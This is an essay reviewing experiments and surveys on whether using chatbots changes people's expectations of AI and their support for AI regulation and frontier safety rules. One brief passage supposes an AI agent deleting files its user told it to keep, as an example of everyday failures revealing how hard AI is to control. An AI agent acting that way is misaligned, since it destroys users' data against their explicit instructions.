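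Dreyfuss and Raux's theory also explains how a low opinion of AI can last. They prove that for someone who projects completely, using AI for only some tasks is never a stable choice, while using it for nothing always is. A person who gives up on ChatGPT after catching an error sees no new results that could correct a belief that is too low. When Dreyfuss and Raux let the technology improve over time in their model, projection first delayed adoption and then led people to use AI even for tasks that humans did better. If public beliefs follow the same path, people will underestimate AI for a while and then overestimate it.

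### A test with parents

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website founded by the economist Emily Oster. Dewey matches each question to a stored answer that staff have checked, so when it picks the wrong one, the user gets good advice about something else.

The researchers showed 905 current or expectant parents five real exchanges with Dewey. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. The useless answers shown to 451 parents were understandable mistakes, and those shown to the other 454 were strange ones. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is an understandable mistake, while advice on brands of baby food is a strange one. Other parents had rated the understandable and strange answers as equally useless.

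Strange mistakes lowered parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy 80% more than understandable mistakes did, and lowered their trust 75% more. The parents then chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a library of articles. Among those who had seen understandable mistakes, 49% chose Dewey, compared with 39% of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second used Dewey.

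The result for links is fairly strong, but the result for later use depends on about 15 people in one group and six in the other. Dewey also differs from ChatGPT, which writes its own answers, and the parents were watching other people's conversations. Still, the experiment separates how much trouble a mistake causes the user from how odd it looks, which everyday experience mixes together. It suggests that a chatbot that makes few but bizarre errors could have a worse reputation than its accuracy warrants.

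### A null result from Microsoft

A more recent experiment found no clear sign that people penalize AI more for failing at easy tasks than at hard ones. For *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a Microsoft Research study, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) recruited 577 American adults to judge an AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each participant watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others.

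Participants then bid for the right to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it sensible to offer exactly what the chance was worth. For someone who is indifferent to risk, a bid of 27 cents implies a 54% chance of success. The bids were as follows:

| Failures in ten attempts | Success rate seen | Average bid | Chance of success the bid implies |
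|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 27 cents | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | 24 cents | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | 21 cents | 42% |

Participants bid less when the tool had made more errors, as expected, but their bids fell much more slowly than its success rate. A few errors did not make them give up on the tool. Bids were low even when it had failed only once. Participants had to write the instructions themselves, and doubts about their own skill probably partly explain the low bids.

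Anthis and colleagues predicted that errors on easy diagrams would reduce bids more than errors on hard ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

One possible reason the Microsoft experiment's results differ from Dreyfuss and Raux's is that a mistake can change what people believe without changing what they pay. In the Microsoft experiment, easy errors lowered participants' expectations of AI's usefulness more than hard errors did. This evidence is weak, however, because the researchers tested for an effect in only one direction, and a test for either direction would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

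Participants also had a better chance to learn what the tool could do. They saw the ten diagrams in roughly ascending or descending order of difficulty, followed by a summary of the results. People can learn to predict a tool even if it fails on simple diagrams and succeeds on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people rely on a machine when its strengths and weaknesses are clear, whether or not they resemble a human's. People readily use calculators even though calculators can only do arithmetic. In Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics experiment, by contrast, participants revised their beliefs after a single result. Ordinary chatbot users are somewhere in between, since they see many results but in no helpful order.

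Easy errors may matter most to people who have little other information about AI. Among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI, Anthis and colleagues found that seeing five easy errors led to significantly lower bids than seeing five hard ones. These people also bid about nine cents less than regular followers of AI who had seen the same easy errors. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

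The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. In the mathematics experiment, an easy failure reduced belief by an extra five percentage points, which would be worth about 2.5 cents on a 50-cent reward. The Microsoft estimate was between one and two cents, with a margin of error of two or three cents either way. The researchers had chosen a sample large enough to detect a difference of about five cents, so they could easily have missed an effect about half that size. Most likely, people do judge AI more harshly for easy mistakes, but usually only slightly.

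### How far one verdict spreads

The complacency claim holds only if users who lose faith in a chatbot's recipes also come to expect less of AI at other tasks, including dangerous ones. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people who have seen an AI's answer to one question revise their expectations about another, which they call the human generalisation function. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

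When the researchers paired questions at random, people usually did not change their minds, so they trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were more likely to have an effect. BERT predicted a 46% chance that someone would revise their view after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. These figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs, because the training data favoured questions that change minds. However, people's actual responses also showed that wrong answers had more effect.

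The predicted effects were strongest between related subjects. A mistake in chemistry was likely to affect expectations about metabolism, while a correct answer about a television comedy did not affect expectations about arithmetic. Failure on a very basic question could also affect expectations about less related subjects. When the AI got a simple question about colour wrong, people were more likely to change their view of whether it could answer a complex chemistry question, but a correct answer had little effect. Dreyfuss and Raux's model would also predict this.

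On this evidence, a bad recipe should do little to change anyone's view of whether AI can break into a computer network. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) suggests that one mistake could affect people's views of an AI's other abilities more broadly. It reports that people expect these abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not. Both findings can be true, because people may assume from the start that an AI is about equally good at everything and still not revise that assumption after one answer.

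Vafa and colleagues also found that better models can give people false confidence. They compared people's expectations of eight models with the models' performance. GPT-4 matched expectations best when people only needed to think a correct answer was more likely than not. When they needed to be 99% sure, it came last, slightly behind much weaker models, because its good answers led people to trust it on questions it got wrong. Consumer AI may therefore lead people to overestimate AI as it improves, whereas the complacency claim assumes that weak products lead people to underestimate it.

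In all these experiments, participants judged the tool or model they had just watched. The researchers did not test whether a poor answer from a free chatbot lowers a person's expectations of a stronger model they have never used. This effect seems more likely when the two models share a name, as the free and paid versions of GPT-6 do, but that is a guess.

The researchers measured trust, expectations, bids and choices of links, but did not ask about policy. A parent who loses faith in Dewey might want fewer rules for AI, as the complacency claim predicts, or more rules, as the backlash claim predicts. To find out which, researchers have to ask people about rules after they have used AI, as some have done.

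### Learning about rare dangers from experience

The mistakes in these experiments were common, but the risks that frontier safety rules address may be rare. People respond differently to a rare event depending on whether they read about it or learn its frequency from experience, which psychologists call the description-experience gap. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) demonstrated the gap with 100 students and six pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The other half clicked buttons to sample the outcomes for as long as they liked, then chose a gamble to play for real money.

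One pair offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10% chance of losing 32, which was slightly worse on average. Among students who had read the odds, 36% chose the risky option, compared with 72% of those who had learned by sampling. Across the six pairs, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. Students who had read the odds chose as if rare events mattered more than they do, and those who had sampled chose as if rare events mattered less than they do.

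One reason is that people take small samples. The typical student sampled only about 15 outcomes per problem, and 78% of students saw the rare event less often than its true probability implied. Students also gave more weight to the outcomes they saw last, which are unlikely to include a rare event. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75% of the final choices, compared with 59% for the first half.

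The same arithmetic applies to a chatbot. If something goes badly wrong in one use out of 1,000, the chance that someone never sees it in 200 uses is

(1 − 0.001)^200 ≈ 82%.

Most of these people will think the chatbot is safer than it is. The other 18% will have seen the problem at least once in 200 uses, at least five times its true rate, and may worry too much. Direct experience can therefore leave most users complacent and a minority alarmed, even if they all use the same product and reason sensibly from what they have seen.

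Psychologists disagree about how much of the gap comes from small samples. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) recount that Fox and Hadar attributed the gap to sampling error in 2006, but argue that sampling error doesn't fully explain it. Telling the public the odds of a rare AI failure may get people to take it seriously if they have simply never seen one, but it may not be enough if they also discount failures they have seen.

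Hertwig and colleagues use vaccination to show how the gap can divide people who have the same facts. Parents may read that about one child in 14,000 has seizures after a particular vaccine, while few doctors have ever met such a case. AI could similarly divide people who know about its dangers only from the news, like the parents, from people who have had hundreds of uneventful chats, like the doctors. If so, using AI could make people less worried about it without lowering their opinion of its abilities. A reliable product would probably produce more of this complacency than a weak one.

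Everyday use may reveal nothing about frontier risks, whereas the 82% calculation assumes that each use has a small chance of revealing the problem. A person who asks a free chatbot for recipes will not learn whether a stronger model could help someone else make a biological weapon, however many recipes they request. A good recipe is equally likely whether or not the stronger model is dangerous, so by Bayes' rule it should not change their view of the danger.

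Some everyday failures are more informative. If an agent deletes files its user told it to keep, the user learns something about how hard AI is to control, one of the concerns behind frontier safety rules. But few people have used an agent so far.

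## Experiments that put AI in people's hands

A few researchers have tested whether contact with AI changes political views by randomly choosing who uses it or works under it, then asking everyone in the study about politics.

### Half an hour with ChatGPT

In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) report the experiment that comes closest to testing the complacency claim. In July 2023, the polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who had ChatGPT accounts. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT on three work tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it.

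Participants first improved a harsh, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute. They then judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, and answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from an American law school admission test. Afterwards they answered questions about their jobs, AI and the role of government. The survey typically took 28 minutes, and the top tenth of each group earned a bonus.

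The appendix gives these results for the questions about AI and jobs:

| Statement | Told not to use ChatGPT | Encouraged to use ChatGPT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 |
| Government should limit the use of some forms of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 |
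| AI, software or a robot will probably replace my job | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 |
| I will probably lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 |

The two differences about jobs could easily be due to chance, but the other four are statistically significant. The ChatGPT group also gave more support to government-provided training, by 0.21 of a point on a five-point scale. Their support was 0.14 higher for a guaranteed job and 0.13 higher for a decent living standard for the unemployed, though both results are borderline. They placed themselves a third of a point further left on an 11-point political scale, perhaps to be consistent with the answers they had just given about social policy.

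Most people in the ChatGPT group still wanted limits on AI, but the eight-point fall in support could matter to a legislator. By the voting inequality given earlier, backing a rule wins more votes than it loses only if opponents are less than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) times as likely as supporters to vote on the issue. This threshold is 2.0 at 66.6% support and 1.4 at 58.3%. This comparison assumes that using ChatGPT does not change how much people care about the issue, which Haslberger and colleagues did not measure.

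The result deserves to be taken seriously. The researchers had publicly registered the opposite prediction, that using ChatGPT would make people more negative about AI, so they are unlikely to have steered the data towards this result. Adjusting for age, sex, education and income leaves the falls at 11.5 points for the threat to humanity and 8.8 for limits. Excluding people who already used ChatGPT every week gives falls of 10.0 and 7.9 points.

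The evidence that ChatGPT affected support for limits is somewhat weaker than the evidence that it affected views of the threat. The researchers tested ten outcomes, so a strict standard would require a *p*-value below 0.005. (The *p*-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if ChatGPT had no effect.) The results for the threat (about 0.001) and for training meet that standard, but the result for limits narrowly misses it at about 0.006. The standard is stricter than necessary when the questions overlap, as these do. A sample of this size can also reliably detect only differences of eight or nine points or more, and effects found near that limit tend to be overestimated, so the true fall in support for limits may well be smaller than eight points.

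### Why pleased users wanted fewer limits

The complacency claim depends on people being disappointed by the product. Haslberger and colleagues considered whether participants were unworried about their jobs because ChatGPT had underwhelmed them, but thought this unlikely because the vast majority of users rated it useful or very useful. Support for limits therefore fell among people who were mostly pleased with ChatGPT.

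The learning claim does not fit the result well either, because it predicts that contact builds support for rules. Its defenders can fairly reply that half an hour with one model is very different from using several generations of a product and noticing how fast they improve, but the best experiment available still does not support the claim.

The result looks more like reassurance from uneventful experience. Participants used ChatGPT for an email and some reading, and it mostly helped. They were then ten points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity, although the tasks had given them almost no evidence about that. A more charitable explanation for some of the change is that people who associated AI with science fiction may have learned that the term also covers a handy writing tool, and answered a vague question about "AI" with that tool in mind.

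A version of the complacency claim could still be right, because a tool can be both useful and visibly limited. At the end of the survey, participants wrote a few sentences on what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on work. After removing 38 answers that ChatGPT had probably written, 37 of them from the group encouraged to use it, Haslberger and colleagues used a statistical model to sort the rest into three themes. The largest theme was the limits of current AI and the continuing need for people. It took up about 1.4 percentage points more of the text in the ChatGPT group, while the theme of job losses and the need for government help took up about 1.3 points less. Both shifts are small but in the direction the complacency claim predicts.

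The experiment cannot settle the matter because it measured perceived risk and support for limits but not how capable participants thought AI was. In the complacency chain, that belief comes before the other two. Someone who liked ChatGPT and thought it too weak to be dangerous would have given the same answers as someone who thought it powerful and trustworthy.

### Gains for oneself, disruption for others

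In this experiment, people wanted more help from the state, in the form of training, without becoming more afraid for their own jobs. This is hard to explain with the usual theory of how technology affects politics, in which new machines make workers fear for their jobs and that fear makes them want the state to insure them against job loss.

Haslberger and colleagues explain this with sociotropic preferences, which are political preferences based on how society is doing rather than on one's own circumstances. On their account, people who use ChatGPT expect to gain from it themselves, but also see that it could disrupt the lives of others who have done nothing wrong, so they want the government to help those people. This need not be pure altruism, since mass unemployment also harms those who keep their jobs, for example by increasing crime.

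If this account is right, hands-on use makes people less keen to restrict AI and more willing to fund responses to its consequences. That would increase support for retraining schemes but weaken support for frontier safety rules. Retraining can't replace those rules, because it can't compensate anyone for a catastrophe.

There is less evidence for this explanation than for the change in opinions. The researchers had not registered it in advance, and they did not ask participants whether they expected other people to lose out. The written answers also fit it poorly, because the ChatGPT group wrote slightly less about displaced workers. The researchers suggest that this group may have thought large-scale help was less likely to be needed, but that makes the group's greater support for such help harder to explain. The increase in support for training came entirely from men, who made up two thirds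 of the sample. A simpler explanation is that people who have just found ChatGPT useful think it is worth teaching others to use such tools.

Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia later published the paper, *Rage against the machine?* (2025), in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, with more cautious claims. In the abstract, they say that exposure to AI strengthens support for "activating" social policy, meaning help such as retraining that gets people into work. They no longer describe the sample as near-representative. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the article, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), still includes the finding about limits. It adds the researchers' warning that people may come to fear for their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful and companies use it more widely.

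### An algorithm as the boss

People also encounter AI when it makes decisions about them, such as when software screens their job applications. A field experiment on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid jobs, tested whether this kind of contact changes political views. It began in February 2023, when only 15% of participants were familiar with ChatGPT.

The researchers surveyed American workers and then offered them more work. One task paid $1, and the other paid $3 and supposedly suited people who were good at seeing the bigger picture. Three days later, the researchers told each worker whether they had qualified for the better-paid task, and said that either an algorithm or a member of the human resources team had made the decision. In fact, the researchers had assigned these outcomes at random, and everyone did the same job, rating how positive each of eight expert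 comments was.

Four to seven days after the job, the workers received a survey from what looked like a different employer. Of the 2,375 people the researchers had invited to take part, 1,502 completed it. The survey asked whether the government should use predictive algorithms instead of people for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and sending out police patrols. The researchers combined eight of these answers into an index.

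Working under an algorithm had no detectable effect on the index, whether the algorithm gave the worker the better task or refused it. The largest estimate was 0.010 of a point, with a margin of error that reaches about 0.025. Opinions also showed no change in a survey straight after the job, so forgetting alone does not explain the null result.

In the final survey, 73% of those assigned by the algorithm correctly said that it had made the decision. Workers assigned by the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment than those assigned by a human, and put less effort into the work. Some who missed out on the $3 task complained that the algorithm didn't know them or might have a bug. They resented the decision but did not conclude that governments should stop using such algorithms.

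The content of the comments had more effect. The researchers also varied the eight comments, giving some workers mostly favourable ones about AI, some mostly unfavourable ones and others comments about fashion. Days later, workers who had read the mostly favourable comments scored 0.043 to 0.045 higher on the index than those who had read about fashion, well above the upper end of the margin for working under an algorithm.

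The effect was clearer on individual policies. Favourable comments made people 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and unfavourable comments made them 8 points less likely. Opinions on using AI in parole decisions hardly changed. Workers who were initially sceptical of AI also became more favourable after reading about its benefits, so the comments did more than confirm existing views. Experiments on news stories and demonstrations test such messages more directly.

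The experiment is only weak evidence against the backlash claim. A rejection that cost someone $2 is a mild grievance, while losing a job or a loan to an algorithm might well have a political effect. The outcome measured is also only loosely related to support for frontier safety rules. A person can want the government to use algorithms to place street lights and also want it to test frontier models strictly.

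### When personal experience becomes political

Political scientists found a similar gap between experience and opinion long before chatbots. People's political views usually depend more on how they think the national economy is doing than on their own finances. Mutz (1994), in *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, found that people's own experiences of unemployment had a stronger effect on their ratings of the president if they had been exposed to news about unemployment. Heavy coverage also made people more likely to judge national unemployment by their own experience.

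People tend to "morselize" their experiences, treating each as a separate event with no wider meaning. A worker who is made redundant may blame bad luck or one manager. After seeing news reports that thousands of others have lost their jobs, the same worker may see the loss as evidence about the government.

A wrong answer from a chatbot is even easier to treat as a private matter. The user can rephrase the question, switch to another product or give up, all without involving a politician. If Mutz's finding carries over to AI, millions of disappointing chats could have little political effect until journalists or leaders connect them to regulation. The same would be true of good chats, and of the annoyance that the backlash claim depends on. This makes it more plausible that consumer AI influences voters through press coverage, as in Transformer's account of the GPT-5 launch, than directly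 through their own use of it.

Haslberger and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because their participants' opinions changed without any influence from the news. The survey's design may explain the difference. Participants used ChatGPT and then answered questions about AI and government within the same half hour, so they didn't have to make the connection themselves. They also knew from the consent form that the project was about the implications of generative AI. The Mechanical Turk researchers, by contrast, disguised their final survey as unrelated work.

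The kind of contact also differed. Using a helpful tool is pleasant and gives people some control, while being subject to an algorithm's decision offers neither pleasure nor control. Using AI may therefore affect opinion more than being subject to its decisions. To separate this explanation from the one about survey design, researchers could ask ChatGPT users for their opinions a week later in a survey that appears unrelated. Haslberger and colleagues asked only once, so it is not known whether the ten-point fall lasted even a day.

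### A later test with GPT-4o

A newer experiment, *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media* (Møller, Romero and colleagues, 2025), measured opinions before and after people used AI. It recruited 680 Americans in January 2025 and put them in groups of five on a site that resembled Reddit. Each group held three ten-minute discussions, on cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while others had one of four tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The tool most like ordinary consumer AI was a chat assistant beside the discussion, and 94% of the people who had it used it at least once.

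On a five-point scale, comfort with AI on social media rose 0.41 points more among people with the chat assistant than among people without AI. Their belief that AI-generated content is accurate and reliable rose 0.26 points more. But their agreement that "AI should be regulated to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use" changed by almost exactly the same amount as that of people without AI (a difference of −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.24 to 0.24).

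That interval includes modest effects, even one as large as the 0.21-point rise in support for training in the British experiment. The true uncertainty may be somewhat greater, because Møller and colleagues assigned whole groups to each tool, and people who talk to one another may end up with similar opinions. Still, their best estimate is zero, even though using AI clearly made people in the experiment warmer towards it.

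The wording of the questions may explain why the two experiments differed. The British participants considered whether government should "limit the use" of some forms of AI, which sounds like a loss to people who like using it. The Americans considered rules against misuse, which a satisfied user has little reason to oppose. Mandatory testing of frontier models is closer to a rule against misuse than to a limit on everyday use. If wording explains the results, good experiences with chatbots may reduce support for frontier safety rules less than the British figures suggest.

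The experiment also roughly tests the backlash claim, because the AI tools made the discussions worse in some ways. People in the groups with the chat assistant rated other participants' comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control groups did. Participants also used the "dislike" reaction more in the groups with any of the four tools. Yet support for regulating AI did not rise significantly with any tool. However, half an hour of dull comments about oats gives people little reason to want regulation, and participants did not know for certain which comments AI had helped to write.

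### What a better experiment would need

The British participants were not typical of the public. In spring 2023, YouGov looked for people with ChatGPT accounts and found 5,350 among 34,211 people, or about 16%. The resulting sample was 68% male, and 79% of those whose education was known had a degree. The results may not hold for older people or people with no interest in chatbots. The sample did include many people with little experience of AI, since 23% said they never used ChatGPT despite having an account.

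It is also unclear whether the ChatGPT of July 2023 counts as a weak product. Most account holders had the free version, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a model that is weak by today's standards but was new and impressive to many people at the time. Someone using it now, after hearing that AI had proved famous theorems, might be disappointed. A product's political effect may depend on what people expect of it, and expectations have risen a great deal since 2023.

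More recent trials have assigned people to use AI models but did not measure their views on AI rules. *DeliberationBench* (2026) randomly assigned people to discuss a policy topic with one of several recent models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, or to a control group, to test whether the models changed people's opinions on the topic in the same way that discussions among citizens do. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) assigned people to research political topics with Claude, GPT-4 or Mistral, or with an ordinary web search, and measured what they believed about those topics. With a few more questions, either trial could have shown whether using a stronger model changes views on AI rules.

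Researchers who ask about AI rules have mostly varied what people hear about AI, not what AI they use. *AI labor politics*, a working paper, notes that recent work has focused on the effects of information and that little is known about how AI affects political behaviour. *Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in December 2025, gives people different information and measures their support for regulating AI. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, which ran in June 2026, showed participants videos and used an index to measure support for AI regulation.

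No published experiment appears to have repeated Haslberger and colleagues' test with a model from 2025 or 2026. None appears to have given some people a weak model and others a strong one and then asked both groups about AI rules, which is the comparison most needed to test the complacency claim. If that claim is right, the weak-model group should want fewer rules. But if satisfaction with the product reduces support for rules, the strong model should reduce it more. The backlash claim also implies more support in the weak-model group, provided the model is bad enough to annoy people.

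To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure participants' beliefs about AI's capability separately from their satisfaction with it, and ask about specific frontier safety rules as well as "AI" in general. They would also need tasks on which the two models visibly differ. One such task might be a day's programming, which a strong agent would complete in front of the participant. Editing an email would not show the difference, because a weak model can already do it well.

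Such an experiment would have to be large. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is roughly

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²,

where *p* is the average level of support and *d* is the smallest difference that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting. With support at around 60%, a four-point difference requires about 2,350 people in each group. Comparing a weak model, a strong model and no AI would therefore take about 7,000 people, nearly seven times as many as Haslberger and colleagues recruited.

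## Surveys at one moment: do people who use AI want fewer rules?

The experiments on AI use and support for rules tested no more than half an hour of use. Surveys can compare people who have used AI for years with people who never have, and they reach far more of the public. But people choose whether to use AI, so differences between the groups may not come from using it. In the American surveys from 2026, frequent users expect much more good from AI than non-users do, but want it regulated almost as much.

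### Users and non-users in 2026

The most useful breakdown is in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys of about 1,300 American adults each. The researchers sorted people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Heavy users had used it "many times" or almost every day, light users at least once and non-users never. The June and July survey had these results:

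| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Government has done about the right amount | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| Government has done too much | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| AI will be bad for the US over ten years | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| AI will be bad for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| AI will be bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |
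| AI will be bad for children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |

Heavy users were eight points less likely than non-users to say that government had done too little. The margin of error on that difference is about nine points for groups of this size, so it could be due to chance. The gap was similar in the February and March survey, where 67% of non-users and 60% of heavy users gave this answer, but most of the same people took part in both surveys, so the second result only weakly confirms the first. A small real difference is still the most likely explanation, because heavy users were also less likely than light users to give this answer in both surveys.

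Even if the gap is real, it does not mean that heavy users are hostile to regulation. Only 6% of them thought government had done too much, compared with 13% of non-users. The share answering "too little" exceeded the share answering "too much" by 58 points among non-users and 57 among heavy users. The main difference is that heavy users were roughly twice as likely to think government had got it about right.

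Heavy users and non-users differ far more in what they expect from AI than in whether they want it regulated. Non-users were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to be bad for the country, and in the earlier survey 72% of heavy users but only 31% of non-users expected it to help medical research. If support for regulation closely followed general optimism, heavy users would want much less regulation than non-users. One reason they don't may be that they are just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. Party also matters more than use, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans saying government had done too little.

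A Johns Hopkins University poll of 2,122 adults in April and May 2026 found the same support for rules. According to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026), 79% wanted a legal right to deal with a person in medical and mental health care, and 75% wanted to be told when they were dealing with AI. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, said the team was surprised that daily users and people with a positive view of AI also wanted regulation. The newspaper gives no percentages for daily users, so the size of any gap between them and other adults is unclear.

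*Views of AI and data centers* (Russell, Smith and Cousens, 2025) reports that 60% of registered voters wanted more regulation in December 2025, including majorities of both users and non-users. Support could still differ considerably between the two groups. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that, of 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation. Half of all adults and 48% of daily users described themselves as worried about AI.

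Users may differ more over who should write the rules. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) asked whose judgement on AI regulation people would trust more, their member of Congress's or an AI company chief executive's. Among all adults, 34% chose the member of Congress, 26% chose the executive and 40% were unsure. Daily users chose the member of Congress at the same rate, but 44% chose the executive and fewer were unsure. This could matter for frontier safety rules, because someone who wants AI tightly controlled may still prefer a company's own tests to a government review.

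Distrust of government is common in the wider public too. Gottfried and colleagues found in February 2026 that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Voters who want rules but expect them to fail may put little pressure on legislators to pass them.

### Young adults and the ecological fallacy

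In the same Pew survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. The negative share was 48% among adults under 30, 39% among those aged 30 to 49 and 37% among those 50 and over. Adults under 30 were also the most pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves, although they use chatbots the most. These age differences fit the backlash claim that using AI makes people more negative about it, but they don't show that use is the cause.

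That conclusion commits the ecological fallacy, inferring something about individuals from a pattern among groups. Suppose that 40% of young users and 60% of young non-users expect AI to harm society, compared with 20% of older users and 40% of older non-users. In both age groups, users are less likely to expect harm, by 20 points. But if two thirds of young people and a quarter of older people use AI, 47% of the young and 35% of the old will expect harm, so the age group with more users is also the one more likely to expect harm.

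In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But heavy users were far less negative than non-users, so young adults must have other reasons for their pessimism. Worry about jobs is an obvious candidate. Adults under 30 were 19 percentage points more likely than the oldest group to expect AI to harm employment, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs.

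Age is also a poor guide to views on regulation. The share who thought government had done too little was 74% among under-30s, 64% among people aged 30 to 49 and 70% among those aged 65 and over. The 30-to-49 group had the lowest share and the most heavy users, but concluding from this that use reduces support would be the same fallacy.

### What the regression studies found

Regression lets researchers compare people who differ in their use of AI but are alike in other measured ways, such as age and education. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) applied it to the 2023 Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 American adults. They studied support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI. The ban measure averaged support for bans on smarter-than-human AI, the data centres that could train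 it, and sentient AI.

Their measure of exposure averages how often people encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI. Its coefficients were as follows, in standard deviations of support for each standard deviation of exposure:

| Held constant | Slowing development | Banning advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and political orientation | −0.16 | −0.06 (not significant) |
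| The same, plus trust in government, companies and AI | 0.03 (not significant) | 0.09 |
| The same, plus perceived risk | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.01 (not significant) |

The only clear negative result is the first, and it is small. A standard deviation more exposure went with about a quarter of a point less support for slowing AI, on a seven-point scale. The coefficients for perceived risk in the last model are much larger, at 0.51 for slowing and 0.61 for bans. (A variant of that model with a broader measure of trust in government has a coefficient of 0.16 for exposure and slowing, but this exactly repeats the entry for trust in government and is probably a misprint.)

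The negative link between AI use and support for slowing AI disappears once the model includes trust. People who already trust AI may use it more and also want fewer restrictions, in which case use itself has no effect. Or use may build trust, which may then reduce support for restrictions. Controlling for trust would then hide a real effect of use. A survey taken at one moment cannot distinguish these explanations because it does not record whether trust or use came first.

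The survey does suggest that perceived risk is not the main connection. Exposure had a correlation of 0.49 with trust in AI but only −0.11 with perceived risk, and perceived risk had a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing. If exposure were related to support only through perceived risk, the two would have a correlation of about

−0.11 × 0.60 ≈ −0.07.

The actual correlation was weak, at −0.21. On these figures, the complacency claim (that contact with AI reduces support by making AI seem less dangerous) would account for only about a third of it.

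In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) had a more direct measure, use of an AI writing tool such as ChatGPT. They surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Users were only slightly less worried about eight possible outcomes of AI, including election fakes and robot carers (a coefficient of −0.26 on a seven-point scale), but much more supportive of developing AI further (+0.86 on a seven-point scale).

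Palm and colleagues did not ask about support for particular rules. They also controlled for whether people thought scientists should understand all of AI's problems before releasing more of it, and whether Silicon Valley should be free to innovate. Because these views are so close to support for regulation, controlling for them may understate the total difference between users and non-users. The paper also cites a 2024 study by Horowitz and colleagues, in which people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons. Familiarity with AI may make people comfortable with its ordinary uses but not with dangerous ones.

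### Using AI and knowing about it

The largest recent study found that people who know more about AI support regulation more. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. They asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". Agreement was higher among people who saw AI as a risk and among those who correctly answered three factual questions (the answers were face recognition, Anthropic and deepfakes). Trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology were not significantly associated with agreement.

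The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary regulatory proposals. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed to protect people's safety than if it aimed to promote innovation. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly.

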